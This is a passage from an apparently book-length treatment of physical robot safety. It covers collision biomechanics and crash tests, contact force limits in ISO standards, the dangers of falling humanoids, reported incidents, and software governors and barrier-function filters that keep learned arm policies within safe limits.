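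An elastic joint has a spring between the motor and the link. In a short, hard collision, the link can stop before the spring has compressed far, so the person is hit by the link's mass and very little of the motor's. A springy arm is less precise, however, because it sways when it picks something up. The spring can also store energy and release it suddenly, moving the link faster than the motor could.

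A variable-stiffness joint is meant to recover some of that precision. In one arrangement, two motors pull against each other through springs that stiffen as they stretch, much as the biceps and triceps pull on an elbow. When both motors pull harder, the joint stiffens without moving. The robot can then be stiff while it places a glass and soft while it swings its arm across the room. This design needs a second motor, adds weight and complicates control. It is also less intrinsically safe, because the software has to choose the soft setting at the right moment. The designer can therefore rely only on the protection that remains if the joint gets stuck at its stiffest.

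A motor is backdrivable if a person can turn it by pushing on the arm. With such a motor, if the kitchen robot pinned the woman's wrist against the table and then stopped, she could push the arm off. High gear ratios often prevent this because friction in the gears resists the push. Low ratios help but make the arm weaker, as already described. An arm that moves freely also sinks when the power fails unless it has a brake.

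The Wolfrom gearbox in the June 2026 paper is meant to combine a high ratio with backdrivability, which would make an arm both strong and easy to push. Backdrivability depends largely on friction, but reflected inertia depends on the gear ratio and the rotor. Even a frictionless gearbox with a ratio of 100 would add 4 kilograms to the effective mass of the hand in the earlier example. Low friction would therefore help someone push away a slow arm more than it would soften a blow from a fast one.

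A magnetorheological clutch contains a fluid that thickens in a magnetic field. When the load exceeds what the fluid can transmit, the clutch slips and does not pass on the motor's full momentum. The strongest field the clutch can produce limits the force it transmits, even if the controller commands more. *Preliminary investigation of the design space of geared magnetorheological actuators*, from June 2025, explores ways to combine these clutches with gears for safer arms and evaluates them by collision force. Gears placed after the clutch would again multiply the inertia of any parts before them that still turn with the joint.

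### PHRIENDS and the reversal of roles

Makers of industrial robots traditionally got accuracy from a rigid body and safety from the control system. PHRIENDS, a European project that ran from October 2006 to September 2009, set out to reverse these roles. Its aim, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, was to "design robots that are intrinsically safe, and control them to deliver performance".

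When software fails to control a rigid, heavy arm, the arm can break a person's bone. The same failure in a soft, light arm should mostly cause a shaky hand and some spilled soup. This is a large advantage when a learned policy controls the arm, because nobody can list the policy's errors in advance.

The PHRIENDS project stated a stricter requirement, that a robot should never harm people around it, directly or indirectly, in regular operation or in failure. The project aimed to produce motors, control methods and planning software for others to combine, rather than a complete robot that would meet this requirement.

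The partners relied on sensing and control as well as the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Università di Roma "La Sapienza", 2010) reports that the Rome group worked on detecting collisions from the robot's own joint sensors, without cameras or a sensing skin, and on reactions such as pulling the arm away. The group also developed control methods for elastic and variable-stiffness joints. A study by EURON, the network behind the roboethics roadmap, provided the scientific basis for the project. Work on the roadmap and engineering work on robot safety were thus under way in the same European network at about the same time.

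### Measuring a blow to the head

PHRIENDS also helped to pay for DLR's analysis of what happens when a robot hits someone. For a measure of injury, roboticists turned to car-safety research and its Head Injury Criterion, or HIC:

HIC = max over t₁ and t₂ of (t₂ − t₁) × [ (1 / (t₂ − t₁)) ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5

The integral runs from t₁ to t₂, in seconds, and a(t) is the head's acceleration in multiples of g, the acceleration of gravity. The square brackets contain the average acceleration over that interval. The tester chooses the interval, which can be up to 36 milliseconds long in the version DLR used, to give the highest result.

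The exponent makes a hard jolt count for much more than a gentle one. An acceleration of 100 g lasting 10 milliseconds gives 0.01 × 100^2.5 = 1,000, which is a long-standing limit in car testing. Half the acceleration for the same time gives about 177.

The exponent of 2.5 also greatly magnifies mistakes with units. In 2004 Bicchi and Tonietti, and separately Zinn and colleagues, published pioneering analyses of robots hitting people at 1 to 2 metres per second. Haddadin and colleagues explain that both groups entered the acceleration in metres per second squared instead of g. Since 1 g is 9.81 metres per second squared, this multiplies the result by 9.81^2.5, or about 300. A harmless value of 29 becomes roughly 8,700, far above the limit for a car crash. The DLR group published a correction in 2007, and Bicchi and other colleagues followed in 2008.

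### Crash tests with robots

The DLR researchers tested their Lightweight Robot III at the crash-test centre of ADAC, the German automobile club. The arm weighs 14 kilograms and can carry about as much. They fitted it with a 1-kilogram impactor, chose a posture that gave an effective mass of about 4 kilograms, and struck a standard crash-test dummy at five speeds from 0.2 to 2 metres per second. Every measure for the head, neck and chest fell within the lowest quarter of the green range used by Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme.

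The robot arm then struck a human volunteer at up to 1.5 metres per second on the head and 2.7 on the chest, abdomen and shoulder. It continued its programmed movement after each contact, and the researchers observed no injury. They call this the "ultimate proof" of a very low injury risk in blunt collisions with this arm. That claim is too strong for a home robot, because we can learn little about frail people from one volunteer.

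To study the effect of mass, Haddadin and colleagues tested three industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kilograms. Certified crash tests are expensive, so they built a simpler dummy head that gave the same HIC values and contact forces. The largest robot's HIC values were close to those of the 235-kilogram robot, even though it weighed ten times as much. At speeds up to 2 metres per second, the estimated probability of a serious injury (level 3 or above on a scale from 0 to 6) was at most about 0.15 per cent.

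The two-mass formula explains the result. As m_R grows, μ approaches m_H, and beyond a certain point extra robot mass makes almost no difference. Haddadin and colleagues express the peak force as a share of the highest value it can reach at a given speed:

√( m_R / (m_R + m_H) )

They calculate that an effective mass of 17 kilograms already produces 90 per cent of the maximum, which implies a head of about 4 kilograms. A blow from a very heavy robot at 2 metres per second (7.2 kilometres an hour) to a head that is free to move is much like running into a wall at that speed. It hurts but is very unlikely to kill.

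The effect of speed has no such ceiling. When the researchers raised the largest robot's speed from 2.9 to 3.7 metres per second, the HIC rose from 135 to 246 and the estimated probability of serious injury from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent. This 28 per cent increase in speed raised the HIC by 82 per cent, close to the rise expected from the exponent of 2.5 if the length of the jolt stays the same.

The 54-kilogram robot produced lower HIC values than the much lighter DLR arm because it held its tool in a coupling that breaks away under too much force, so only 1.4 kilograms took part in the collision. For a head that was free to move, this purely mechanical safeguard lowered HIC more than removing 40 kilograms from the robot's body would have.

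### Too fast for a reflex

In the hard impacts at ADAC, having the robot stop when it detected a collision made no difference, so it could not substitute for a soft body. Contact with the head lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds, and the peak of the impact had almost passed before the joint sensors registered much. Even when a sensor on the impactor itself triggered the reaction, which amounts to ideal detection, the injury measures did not change, because the motors could not take energy out of the arm quickly enough.

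Making the joints of DLR's arm softer did not give the head more protection against a hard blow either. The arm's gears and torque sensors are already flexible enough to decouple the motors from the links during such a short contact. In simulations with three different joint stiffnesses, the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) was 28.8 each time. A very stiff, heavy industrial arm might benefit from some flexibility.

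That weakens part of the earlier case for very soft joints. Contact with a softer part of the body, such as the arm, lasts longer, and Haddadin and colleagues think lower joint stiffness might reduce the force there. Such contact is closer to the kitchen accident than a blow to the skull is. They also found that elastic joints can protect the robot's own gears. Yet because speed matters most, they conclude that a springy joint running at its full speed may be more dangerous than a stiff one. They found a soft covering to be the effective countermeasure.

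### When the person cannot move away

These reassuring results all assume that the head is free to move. If it is against a wall, m_H is in effect the mass of the building, so the reduced mass equals the robot's effective mass and the force no longer levels off. The table compares the two situations. Its shares come from the formula for a 4-kilogram head, and its forces come from DLR's simulations of a forehead trapped against something solid and hit at 2 metres per second, without the breakaway coupling.

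| Robot's weight | Effective mass | Free head: share of maximum force | Trapped forehead: force | Fracture predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 kg | 4 kg | 71% | 3,500 N | No |
| 54 kg | 12 kg | 87% | 6,900 N | Yes |
| 235 kg | 67 kg | 97% | 16,300 N | Yes |
| 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | almost 100% | 86,300 N | Yes |

From the lightest robot to the heaviest, the force on a free head rises by less than half, while the force on a trapped head rises about 25 times. Injuries to a trapped chest also get worse as the robot gets heavier, and the largest robots could kill. At 1 metre per second, the DLR arm caused none of the injuries that the researchers examined, even when the head was trapped.

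Trapping is also common. Haddadin and colleagues cite a report by the American union United Auto Workers in which most robot injuries involved a clamped part of the body. Those accidents happened in factories, but a home also has many surfaces a robot could trap someone against, such as walls, worktops and bed frames. The woman's forearm could slide across the table if the robot's arm hit it from the side, but would be pinned against the table if the arm came down from above.

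Even a slow, light arm can trap someone dangerously when it is almost straight. As the elbow straightens, the same motor torque pushes harder and harder along the arm, in theory without limit. A person can push a heavy wardrobe best with nearly locked elbows for the same reason. The DLR team calculated that a rigid arm of this type could break a trapped upper jaw if contact began as much as 27 centimetres before full stretch.

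A reflex does work here, because the squeeze builds up slowly. Even a fairly insensitive collision detector, set to trigger at a tenth of the maximum joint torque, cut the dangerous zone to about 2 centimetres. The designer could also keep the arm from straightening fully, which Haddadin and colleagues say would hardly restrict its normal use. A mechanical stop at the elbow would do this without any software.

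### Broken bones in the face

The HIC is calculated from the head's acceleration, but a cheekbone can break without much acceleration. The researchers noticed that contact forces reached thousands of newtons while the HIC stayed low, so they looked at fractures of the face and skull.

Their simulations, which used the stiffest bones in the medical literature as a worst case, were much less reassuring. For a heavy robot, a speed between 0.5 and 1 metre per second was enough to break every bone they examined except the frontal bone of the forehead, which could withstand about 2 metres per second. A robot with an effective mass under 5 kilograms could move considerably faster, but even a light arm moving at 2 metres per second put the upper jaw at risk.

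The units error had made the HIC values for robот impacts about 300 times too high, and the corrected values made robots look almost harmless. But the HIC measures the risk of life-threatening injuries in car crashes, which happen at much higher speeds. A robot speed limit based on the HIC alone could have allowed a blow that breaks a jaw.

It is hard to say how cautious the fracture limits are. In drop tests with cadaver heads, fractures usually did not occur below 50 joules, though another study found them at 37. DLR's worst-case model predicts a broken forehead at only 10 joules. Haddadin and colleagues estimate their own safety margin at about a factor of two. They criticise the stricter limits in the ISO robot standard of the time for restricting robots without a basis in injury research.

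They also warn that the cadaver data vary widely and do not apply to children or elderly people, the people a home robot is likely to help or entertain. Setting a force limit is therefore largely a matter of prevention for a healthy adult, but the same limit involves a good deal of guesswork for a woman in her eighties with thin bones, and a lower one would be a precaution. The main tests also did not measure forearm injuries, such as the broken bone in the kitchen.

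### Newer injury data

Recent work has moved towards milder injuries. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (2026) studies pain to help develop a collision dummy, because an ISO specification now sets the pain threshold as the limit for robots that share a workspace with people. That threshold varies with the body part, the contact area and whether the pressure is brief or continuous. Earlier research cited in the study also found a lower threshold in people with obesity. A single limit for everyone will therefore be too strict for some people and too lax for others.

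*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoids into twelve types. Falls onto a person are the largest group, with 18 events. Another 15 were blows from an arm or the torso, 12 were crushing or pinching during a handover, and 10 were contact with a swinging leg. A lighter or softer body could plausibly have reduced the harm in these 55 events, 44 per cent of the total, but would have helped much less in the 20 events that involved dropped objects or tools.

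However, the categories overlap. "Arm/torso strike" describes what happened to the person, while "perception-error motion", with 13 events, describes why the robot moved. The kitchen accident would fit both. The counts also don't include how many hours people spent near the robots, so a designer can't use them to estimate how likely any of these accidents is in a home.

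## Contact limits, sharp tools and robots that can fall

If pain sets the limit for a robot that works beside people, its designers need to know how much force causes pain. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, gives maximum forces and pressures for different parts of the body, which engineers can convert into a top speed for an arm. The method suits a blunt, light arm that bumps into a healthy adult. It is much less useful when the robot is holding a bread knife, hits a toddler or falls over.

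### From pain to a force limit

The idea of basing safety limits on pain is older than the specification. Haddadin and colleagues report that in 1996 Yamada and others tested how much pain volunteers could tolerate and treated pain as a suitable basis for a limit. In a typical experiment, a machine presses a blunt probe against the skin with slowly rising force and stops when the volunteer reports pain. Researchers can test volunteers for pain but not for injuries such as broken bones, and in a healthy adult pain usually comes well before lasting damage.

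Earlier rules were cruder. The 2006 version of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, allowed a robot to work with people if it met one of three conditions: a tool speed of at most 0.25 metres per second, a power of at most 80 watts, or a static force of at most 150 newtons. The same limits applied to a 14-kilogram robot arm and a two-tonne one, and to contact with a thigh or a finger.

ISO revised the standard in 2025 and moved the content of ISO/TS 15066 into its second part, according to IBF Solutions. An engineer can now choose among three kinds of collaboration. A person can guide the robot by hand, the robot can slow down and stop as someone approaches, or the robot can touch people as long as its power and force stay within limits. Only the last, power and force limiting, depends on knowing how much contact a person's body can take.

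The revision also puts robots that pose no significant hazard into a separate class, and their control systems have to meet a lower standard of reliability. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the changes for this class include a test of the maximum force each arm can exert. A maker who can show that an arm is too weak to do much harm therefore has less to prove about its control system, which is the main attraction of an intrinsically safe body.

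The thresholds may still change. According to *Collaborative Safety*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, work on a successor to the 2016 specification began in June 2025, with a first part on biomechanical thresholds and data.

### From a force limit to a speed

In the two-mass model of a collision, the tissue has to absorb an energy of ½μv², where μ is the reduced mass. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F has stored F²/2k. If F is the highest force we allow, the two energies are equal at the highest speed we can allow:

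½μv² = F²/2k, so v = F / √(μk), with μ = (1/m_human + 1/m_robot)⁻¹

In this example, a robot has an effective mass of 12 kilograms and an illustrative force limit of 280 newtons for a brief blow to either the chest or the hand. If the chest has an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre (25,000 newtons per metre), the reduced mass is 9.2 kilograms and the robot may move at about 0.58 metres per second. For a hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, the reduced mass is 0.57 kilograms and the permitted speed rises to about 1.35 metres per second.

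The robot is allowed to hit a free hand more than twice as fast as a chest, even though the hand is three times as stiff. A free hand weighs so little that it is quickly knocked aside, so its tissue has to absorb only a small part of the robot's energy. The chest stays in place longer, and the robot has to push against it.

That advantage disappears if the hand is lying on a table and the arm comes down on it. As with a trapped head, the reduced mass rises to the robot's full 12 kilograms. The pressure may also last longer, which calls for a lower limit, so the last column of the table assumes half the force.

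| Body part | Free to move, 280 N | Trapped, 280 N | Trapped, 140 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 0.58 m/s | 0.51 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| Hand | 1.35 m/s | 0.30 m/s | 0.15 m/s |

Trapping barely changes the permitted speed for the chest, but it cuts the permitted speed for the hand by more than three quarters, so the hand now determines the robot's speed limit. The gripper crosses 60 centimetres of table in under half a second at 1.35 metres per second, but takes four seconds at 0.15. A designer could have software choose the slow speed only when the arm moves down towards a surface, but then the protection would depend on software again. For the robot's body alone to guarantee protection, the arm has to be slow all the time, or lighter, or better padded.

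The formula also shows that the old speed condition, 0.25 metres per second for every robot, was too strict for some robots and far too lax for others. At that speed, an arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms would hit a free chest with about 75 newtons, far below the limit in the example. The largest robot in the DLR study, with an effective mass of 1,870 kilograms, would hit a trapped hand with nearly 3,000 newtons.

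A speed limit does nothing about the slow squeeze of a nearly straight arm, so the designer has to limit that force separately.

### The household supplies the tools

The calculation assumes that whatever touches the person is blunt. Suppose the kitchen robot is holding a bread knife whose edge is 0.02 millimetres wide, and 2 centimetres of it rest against the woman's skin. The contact area is 0.4 square millimetres. A push of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, produces a pressure of 25 newtons per square millimetre, roughly 90 times that of a 280-newton blow spread over 10 square centimetres. Any arm strong enough to be useful can cut someone with a sharp knife, and a sideways movement makes the cut worse.

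Sharp grippers cause the same problem. Fortune (2023) relays a report by The Information, based on two unnamed witnesses, of a 2021 accident at Tesla's Texas factory. An engineer was working on three industrial robots and didn't realise that one was still switched on. It allegedly pinned him against a surface and pushed its claws into his back and arm until another worker pressed an emergency stop. Tesla did not answer Fortune's questions, but it had reported to the county that a robot had given a worker a cut or open wound. The robot was not a humanoid. If the account is right, the man was trapped and cut, and a test with a blunt probe doesn't cover the claws or the continued pushing.

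Force hardly matters when a robot carries hot soup, because the burn depends on the temperature and amount of liquid. An elastic arm may even spill more than a stiff one, because it sways.

In a factory, the company that installs a robot is responsible for its tools. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current first part of ISO 10218, treats a robot as an incomplete machine. The installer completes it by adding a gripper or a welding torch, and the second part of the standard covers the finished application. A home has no such installer. When the woman hands the robot a new tool from the kitchen drawer, she completes the machine herself without any risk assessment.

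The maker can take back some of that responsibility through the design of the body. A gripper that can hold plates and cups but not thin handles would be unable to pick up most knives, and a carrying tray with a deep rim and a lid would contain most spills. Both make the robot less useful. A maker who wants the robot to slice bread must rely on software to recognise a knife and treat it differently, and the quality of the arm then matters much less.

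ISO is drafting common safety requirements for industrial and service robots, but the Institute for Standardization of Serbia lists dangerous loads, such as molten metals, acids and bases, among the hazards that the draft does not cover. Some of these substances are also found in homes, where many people keep drain cleaner, which is often a strong base, under the sink.

### Children and frail people

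A pain limit measured on healthy adults may not suit a child, and the formula can mislead a designer who tries to adjust it. If she changes only the chest mass, from an adult's 40 kilograms to a child's 10, the permitted speed rises from 0.58 to 0.76 metres per second, because a lighter body is easier to push aside. To get a sensible answer, she also needs to lower the force limit. Halving it reduces the speed to 0.38 metres per second, but she has little basis for choosing half rather than a third, since few ethics committees would approve pain tests on children.

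The safe speed for a robot arm also depends on the height of the people near it. An arm that moves at the level of an adult's hip can hit a small child in the face, so a designer who bases the speed limit on contact with the hip may choose the wrong limit. Software could slow the arm when a child is present, if it can tell children from adults. An American product liability lawyer suggests in Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home* that makers may have to warn buyers that a robot can't reliably do this. Such a warning would be accurate, but it would leave parents to prevent the accident.

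Older people pose a different problem for the method, because they may not feel pain before they are injured. Someone whose nerves no longer work well may feel a dangerous squeeze late or not at all, and someone with dementia may feel it but not move away. Thin skin can tear and thin bones can break under forces that would only leave a younger person sore. A healthy adult's pain threshold may therefore be higher than an older person's injury threshold, in which case using it as the limit leaves no safety margin.

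The contact may also injure people by making them fall. In the chest example above, a collision at the permitted 0.58 metres per second would set the chest moving at 0.27 metres per second at most. A fit adult would take a step back, but a woman who needs a walking frame may fall and break her hip, even if the robot stays within its force limit. Haddadin and colleagues include such secondary impacts in their classification of accidents but leave them for future research.

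KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports on a lawsuit in which a parking attendant alleges that a Starship Technologies delivery robot knocked her to the ground in a university garage in 2023. Mail.ru's *Женщина подала в суд после того, как ее сбил робот-доставщик* gives her age as 73 and adds that her representatives claim a fractured spine and some permanent effects. Police noted a wound about 10 centimetres long on her arm. Mail.ru's account includes no response from Starship. The robot was small, with wheels and no arms, so a designer who considered only the dangers of robot arms would have missed this one.

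### When switching off is dangerous

Most machine safety relies on a person or a sensor cutting the power when something goes wrong, and the machine stays put. In the Tesla account, the emergency stop let the engineer get out of the robot's grasp. The wheeled kitchen robot can stop the same way if its arm has a brake.

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance. Cutting the power makes it fall, and it may land on anyone nearby. "If you do that with a humanoid, it can fall over and crush you," the safety engineer Michele Silva says in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. Some of these robots weigh almost 90 kilograms.

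A fall involves far more energy than a blow from an arm. Neura Robotics, a German company, makes a two-legged robot that weighs about 80 kilograms. If its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases 80 × 9.81 × 0.8, or about 630 joules, compared with 8 joules for the 4-kilogram arm moving at 2 metres per second. A 30-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by 70 centimetres releases about 206 joules, so a lighter body reduces the energy considerably, but a fall still involves far more than a safe bump.

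A falling robot also hits at high speed. If a stiff, evenly weighted body of height L topples about its feet, its top reaches the floor at √(3gL), where g is the acceleration of gravity. For a height of 1.7 metres, that is about 7 metres per second, more than three times the speed of the fastest blow in the dummy tests at the German automobile club. The robot would hit a standing person earlier in its fall, at a lower speed, but would hit a toddler on the floor at nearly the full speed.

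Makers have tried several ways to reduce the danger of a falling robot. Neura's founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal (republished in Mint) that his robot first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This reduces the area in danger but not the energy of the fall, so it wouldn't protect a child holding the robot's leg. A robot 1.7 metres tall that falls over at full length can land anywhere within a circle of about 9 square metres, whereas one that folds up lands roughly where it stood.

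A robot's joints determine whether it can fold up without power. An electric motor resists turning when its windings are short-circuited, so a switch that closes by itself when the battery fails could make the knees sink slowly instead of giving way. This protection would be built into the body. A robot that needs working software and a working battery to fold up has no such protection when both have failed.

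Agility Robotics relies more on sensing. Its Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, stops or sits down if it detects that it might hit someone, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Earlier models had to work behind barriers. The company describes the safety control as software-based, and the robot needs power and two working legs to sit down. According to the same article, legged humanoids are less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar machines on wheels.

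The simplest way to keep a robot from falling is to put it on wheels. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics in the base of its robot to keep the centre of mass low, and its co-founder told the Journal that it "will not fall". That claim is too confident for a home. Suppose the kitchen robot weighs 40 kilograms and its wheels stand 25 centimetres from the centre. Tipping it takes about 98 newton metres. If the woman stumbles, grabs the outstretched gripper 55 centimetres beyond the wheels and puts 20 kilograms of her weight on it, she applies 108 newton metres, and the robot falls with her. A soft arm would give way before the robot tipped, so the robot would stay upright but the woman would still fall. Neither outcome is good, but a designer can calculate both in advance and widen the base.

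### Standards for balancing and personal care robots

No published ISO standard covered balancing robots in industry when work on one began. In a proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, the committee explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, does not apply in industry.

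ISO approved the project, ISO 25785-1, in May 2025, and by early 2026 more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part. Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3 gave these figures in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). She said the industry couldn't easily agree on what a humanoid is, because robots differ in their arms, legs and wheels. The group therefore chose to go by whether a robot can fall when its power fails, which also covers four-legged and self-balancing wheeled machines. This seems the better criterion, since a falling robot can injure someone whether or not it looks human.

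By June 2026 the project had reached the committee draft stage, and Franklin expected publication around May 2028. The draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction of travel an operator fully controls. A humanoid that cleans a flat under remote control would fall outside the draft on both counts.

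ISO refers readers to ISO 13482 for robots in homes. The kitchen robot fits this standard much better than ISO 10218, which excludes household products and service robots that the public can use. Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical Governance is essential to building Trust in Robotics and AI Systems*, cite ISO 13482 as a standard with an explicit ethical principle behind it, that personal care robots must be safe. They also point out that most standards are voluntary unless a regulator or a customer insists on them.

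Another ISO project, still a working draft in April 2026, is meant to set out what industrial and service robots have in common. *Robotics — Safety requirements* notes that service robots may be used with people of any age or ability, which is where limits based on healthy adults are weakest.

China may get binding rules at about the same time. In December 2026 its industry ministry asked for comments on plans for nine mandatory standards for humanoids, with 18 months to develop each, according to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026). 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that the subjects include mechanical and electrical safety. If drafting began in January 2027 and kept to schedule, the standards would be ready in mid-2028.

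By then there will be many more robots. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that a ministry official expected China to produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. Even if output stayed at that level, factories would make another 150,000 in the 18 months it takes to write the standards. Makers who want to act sooner have to choose their own limits for falls, with no agreed test to check them against.

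### Incidents and a lawsuit

Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal in mid-2026 that they knew of nobody killed or seriously hurt by their robots, but there had been smaller accidents. At an amusement park in Xinjiang, a humanoid performing martial arts kicked a child, and the organisers stopped the show. The child was not badly hurt, according to official reports. In a Californian restaurant, a robot moved out of control and hit a table, sending dishes and food flying towards the diners. Kikar HaShabbat's *הוול סטריט ג'ורנל* describes both cases.

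The makers' statement is somewhat reassuring, but they have an interest in making it, and few humanoids have spent much time close to people. Agility says its robots have worked more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. Models before Digit 5 had to stay behind barriers, so most of those hours are probably evidence of how well the barriers work, with very little evidence of what happens when a person stands next to the robot.

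Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid robot company Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Ngo (2025) in *Engineer says he was fired*. Gruendel alleges that he warned executives that the robots could fracture a human skull, and that Figure dismissed him after he raised safety complaints. He also says that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash a quarter of an inch (about 6 millimetres) deep into a steel refrigerator door. Figure says that it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are falsehoods it will discredit in court, according to Thubron in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*.

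The claim about skulls is plausible. In DLR's simulations, a 54-kilogram industrial robot broke a trapped forehead at 2 metres per second, and a humanoid's arm might reach a similar effective mass if its gears add enough. But "powerful enough" leaves out the speed, the posture, the padding and whether the head could move, and each can change the result. Mondaq's article describes foam-padded limbs on the Figure 03, the model that Figure placed in homes for testing in late 2025. Foam would soften a blunt blow, but once fully compressed it would give less protection to a head caught between the arm and a wall. Buyers could judge the risk better from published measurements of the arm's greatest speed and force, with the head free and with it trapped, than from either side's description of the arm.

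## Safe cognitive behaviour: keeping a robot's decisions within limits

A light, padded arm protects a person from a hard blow, but it can't prevent the robot from cutting them with a bread knife or spilling soup on them. A robot that handles such things needs safe cognitive behaviour, meaning software that keeps the robot within safe limits even when it can't reliably identify what is in front of it.

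Staying within safety limits is different from doing the job well. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) had a robot use a learned policy to take blocks from a person's moving hand and put them in a box. The robot succeeded in all 30 attempts, but in every one it also came close enough to touch the hand while moving with more energy than the study's safety limit allowed. The success rate alone would have missed these violations. Counting only violations would also be misleading, because a robot that never moves would have none. Researchers therefore often report "safe success", the share of attempts in which the robot finishes the task without a violation.

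Safe cognitive behaviour doesn't require a robot to reason morally. Predicting the consequences of several actions and choosing the most ethical is a more ambitious aim, closer to a built-in rule of conduct.

### Open-texture risk and safety intelligence

Weng, Chen and Sun (2008), in *Safety Intelligence and Legal Machine Language*, expected tens of thousands of robots to enter homes and workplaces before anyone had written clear safety guidelines for them. They were concerned with "open texture risk", the danger that arises when a fairly autonomous robot acts among people in surroundings that nobody can fully describe in advance. Open texture is a term from the philosophy of language and law. For example, a rule against vehicles in a park doesn't settle whether a child may ride a scooter there, and no lawmaker could list every such case beforehand. Robot designers likewise can't list every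 situation a robot might meet in a kitchen. Weng, Chen and Sun use the term "safety intelligence" for what a robot needs to cope with this risk.

Weng and colleagues doubt that Asimov's three laws of robotics are a suitable foundation for an artificial moral agent that keeps people safe. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Weng and colleagues propose an alternative, a "legal machine language" that uses non-verbal information from the robot's sensors and motors. Engineers would build a reflex system modelled on nerves, and legal scholars would define what the reflexes must protect.

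The kitchen accident gives some support to this preference for signals over words. A law against injuring humans has no effect until the software registers a human, and in the kitchen it registered cloth. "Harm" also needs interpretation, since a robot that lets her climb on a stool may be allowing harm or respecting her wishes. A reflex that stops the arm when the torque at a joint exceeds 20 newton metres needs no such judgement, and it works even if the software mistakes a forearm for a tea towel. But the same reflex would stop the robot when a drawer sticks, and somebody had to choose the number. The open texture therefore remains, and the people who write the reflexes now have to deal with it before the robot is sold.

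### Fewer tasks and fewer places

The simplest way to reduce open-texture risk is to let the robot do less. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper about robots in hazardous places such as radioactive sites, recommends that developers define in detail each task's expected inputs and outputs, its steps and the ways it might fail. A description of the whole mission then covers the hazards of the site. Users can see from these definitions what the robot can't do, and testers can check the robot against them.

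For the kitchen robot, "clear the table" might become "carry plates and cups, one at a time, from this table to that worktop while nobody is sitting within a metre and a half". The last condition helps only if the robot can tell that somebody is sitting there. A cruder restriction, such as clearing the table only after the woman has left the kitchen and shut the door, is easier to enforce because it relies on a switch on the door frame instead of the cameras. However, she has to get up first, which she may find difficult.

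A learned policy makes such limits harder to maintain because it will produce a movement for almost any spoken request, including requests its developers never considered. The limits therefore have to be enforced outside the policy, for example by ordinary software that checks each request against a list of permitted tasks before passing it to the policy. EURON advises that operators should be able to limit a robot's autonomy, which requires the same kind of outside control.

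### A simple controller that can take over

Even within a permitted task, the policy can choose a bad movement. The white paper therefore proposes keeping unpredictable components from controlling the motors directly. A "governor" that is easier to analyse sits between them and the motors and checks the learned component's output.

Römer and colleagues built a governor of this kind. Their policy produces a short series of movements at a time, and ordinary software turns the series into a path with exact timings. Up to a thousand times a second, the governor then goes through the following steps:

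1. It takes the next small piece of the path and adds a braking movement that would bring the arm to a halt.
2. It calculates every place the arm could occupy during that piece and the stop, and every place the person could reach in the same time.
3. If the two regions don't overlap, or if the arm would be moving too gently to hurt anyone where they do, the robot carries out the small piece.
4. Otherwise the robot carries out the braking movement that passed the check one step earlier.

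The robot therefore always has a checked stop available. If it starts in a safe state, every step leaves it with a safe way to continue, so by induction it stays safe as long as the assumptions hold. The governor's check doesn't depend on recognising blocks or plates or interpreting the request. A single check took about a fifth of a millisecond.

The arm brakes along the path it was already following. A governor could also make the arm swerve, but that can take it into positions that never occurred in the training recordings, where the policy's next choice is less reliable. The researchers compared the two approaches in a task where the robot sorted red blocks while a person took green ones from the same table. The robot succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts with braking and 43 per cent with a filter that pushed the arm away from the person.

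The researchers limited the energy of a contact to 0.265 joules for a hand that was free to move, 0.014 joules for a hand that the arm could clamp, and 0.001 joules for a fork near the eye. For an arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms, these limits correspond to speeds of about 36, 8 and 2 centimetres per second. Software can impose the lowest speed for only the few seconds when the fork is near a face. A designer could hardly build that limit into the arm permanently, because the arm would then always take half a minute to cross a table.

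### How a safety filter works

A safety filter checks each proposed action and alters or blocks it if it would leave a defined safe set. Many filters rely on a control barrier function, written h. The designer chooses h so that it is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. The filter then permits only those movements for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. While h is large, it may fall quickly. As it gets closer to zero it has to fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. It follows that h(t) is never less than h(0)e^(−αt), so a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one.

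Suppose the kitchen robot has to keep half a metre away from the woman. If d is the distance between them in metres, a suitable function is h = d − 0.5. When the robot approaches at speed v and she stays still, h falls at the rate v, and the condition becomes

v ≤ α(d − 0.5)

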